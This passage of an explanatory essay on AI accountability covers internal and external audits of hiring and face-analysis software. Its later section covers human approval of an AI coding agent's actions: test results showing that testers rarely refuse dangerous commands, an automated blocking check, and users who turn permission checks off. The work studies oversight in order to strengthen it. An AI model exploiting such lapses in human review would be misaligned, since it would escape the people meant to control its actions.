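Internal auditors can examine things that New York's outside auditors often cannot. In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, several of them at Google, published a procedure for auditing an AI system from inside the company before its release. Auditors first establish what the system is for and whom it could harm, then map who is building it and how. They next collect documents about the data and the model, test the system, weigh the risks and plan how to reduce them. At the lender, the mapping stage could reveal that the software team had left the provider's warning about short credit histories off the officers' screen. A table of impact ratios would not show this omission.

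Raji and colleagues presented a method for internal audits, borrowed partly from aerospace and medicine, but did not test whether it prevents harm. Its weakness is that internal auditors work for the company whose product they may have to delay. Outside auditors are more independent but often lack access. Employers usually rent their hiring tools, so neither they nor the auditors they hire can normally inspect the supplier's training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. More recently, *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed a decision through several stages in an end-to-end audit of a public employment agency.

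The clearest evidence that an audit can change a product comes from tests of face-analysis software. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests later that year, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The companies may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that naming a company and repeating the test can lead it to improve its product. The auditors did not need the companies' permission because anyone could submit photographs to the software, whereas testing a lender's model with invented borrowers requires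 the lender's cooperation.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

When a person supervises an AI agent, the record may contain hundreds of approvals a day. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its requests to take single actions, and Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous ones. It had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which was not run. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The later rate is close to the 3% of all requests that ordinary users refuse, which suggests that by then the testers were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

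An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison probably favours the check somewhat, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, and because Anthropic sells the check. False alarms matter too, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. At one company that uses the check, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action.

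High approval rates also leave out the actions that nobody reviews. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had set standing rules that allowed practically any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

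All of these cases would look the same in a log that records only "approved". If the lender's agent sent a wrongful refusal letter, an investigator would need to know how it got through.

| How the action went ahead | What the person saw | What the log should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | The request | Its exact wording, the time before approval and the number of earlier requests |
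| Standing rule | Nothing at the time | The rule, who wrote it and when |
| Checks switched off | Nothing at the time | Who switched them off, and for how long |
| Automated check | Usually nothing | The version of the check and its verdict |

The log should show the time before approval for each action, since an average can hide a burst of careless clicks. If an officer approved 60 letters in five minutes, or five seconds each, the log would make it hard for the lender to claim that a person had reviewed them. It would also help protect the officer if a manager had demanded that pace. Questions about standing rules and automated checks should go to whoever chose them, even if the officer's name is on the session.

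The lender could also ask for fewer approvals. Anthropic's users reject plans far more often than single actions. An officer might therefore do better to review the agent's criteria for refusal letters and read ten letters chosen at random than to click through all 60. Reading ten would take 20 minutes, at two minutes each. If one letter in ten contained a serious error, the officer would have about a 65% chance of reading at least one faulty letter, and could then stop the whole batch before it went out.
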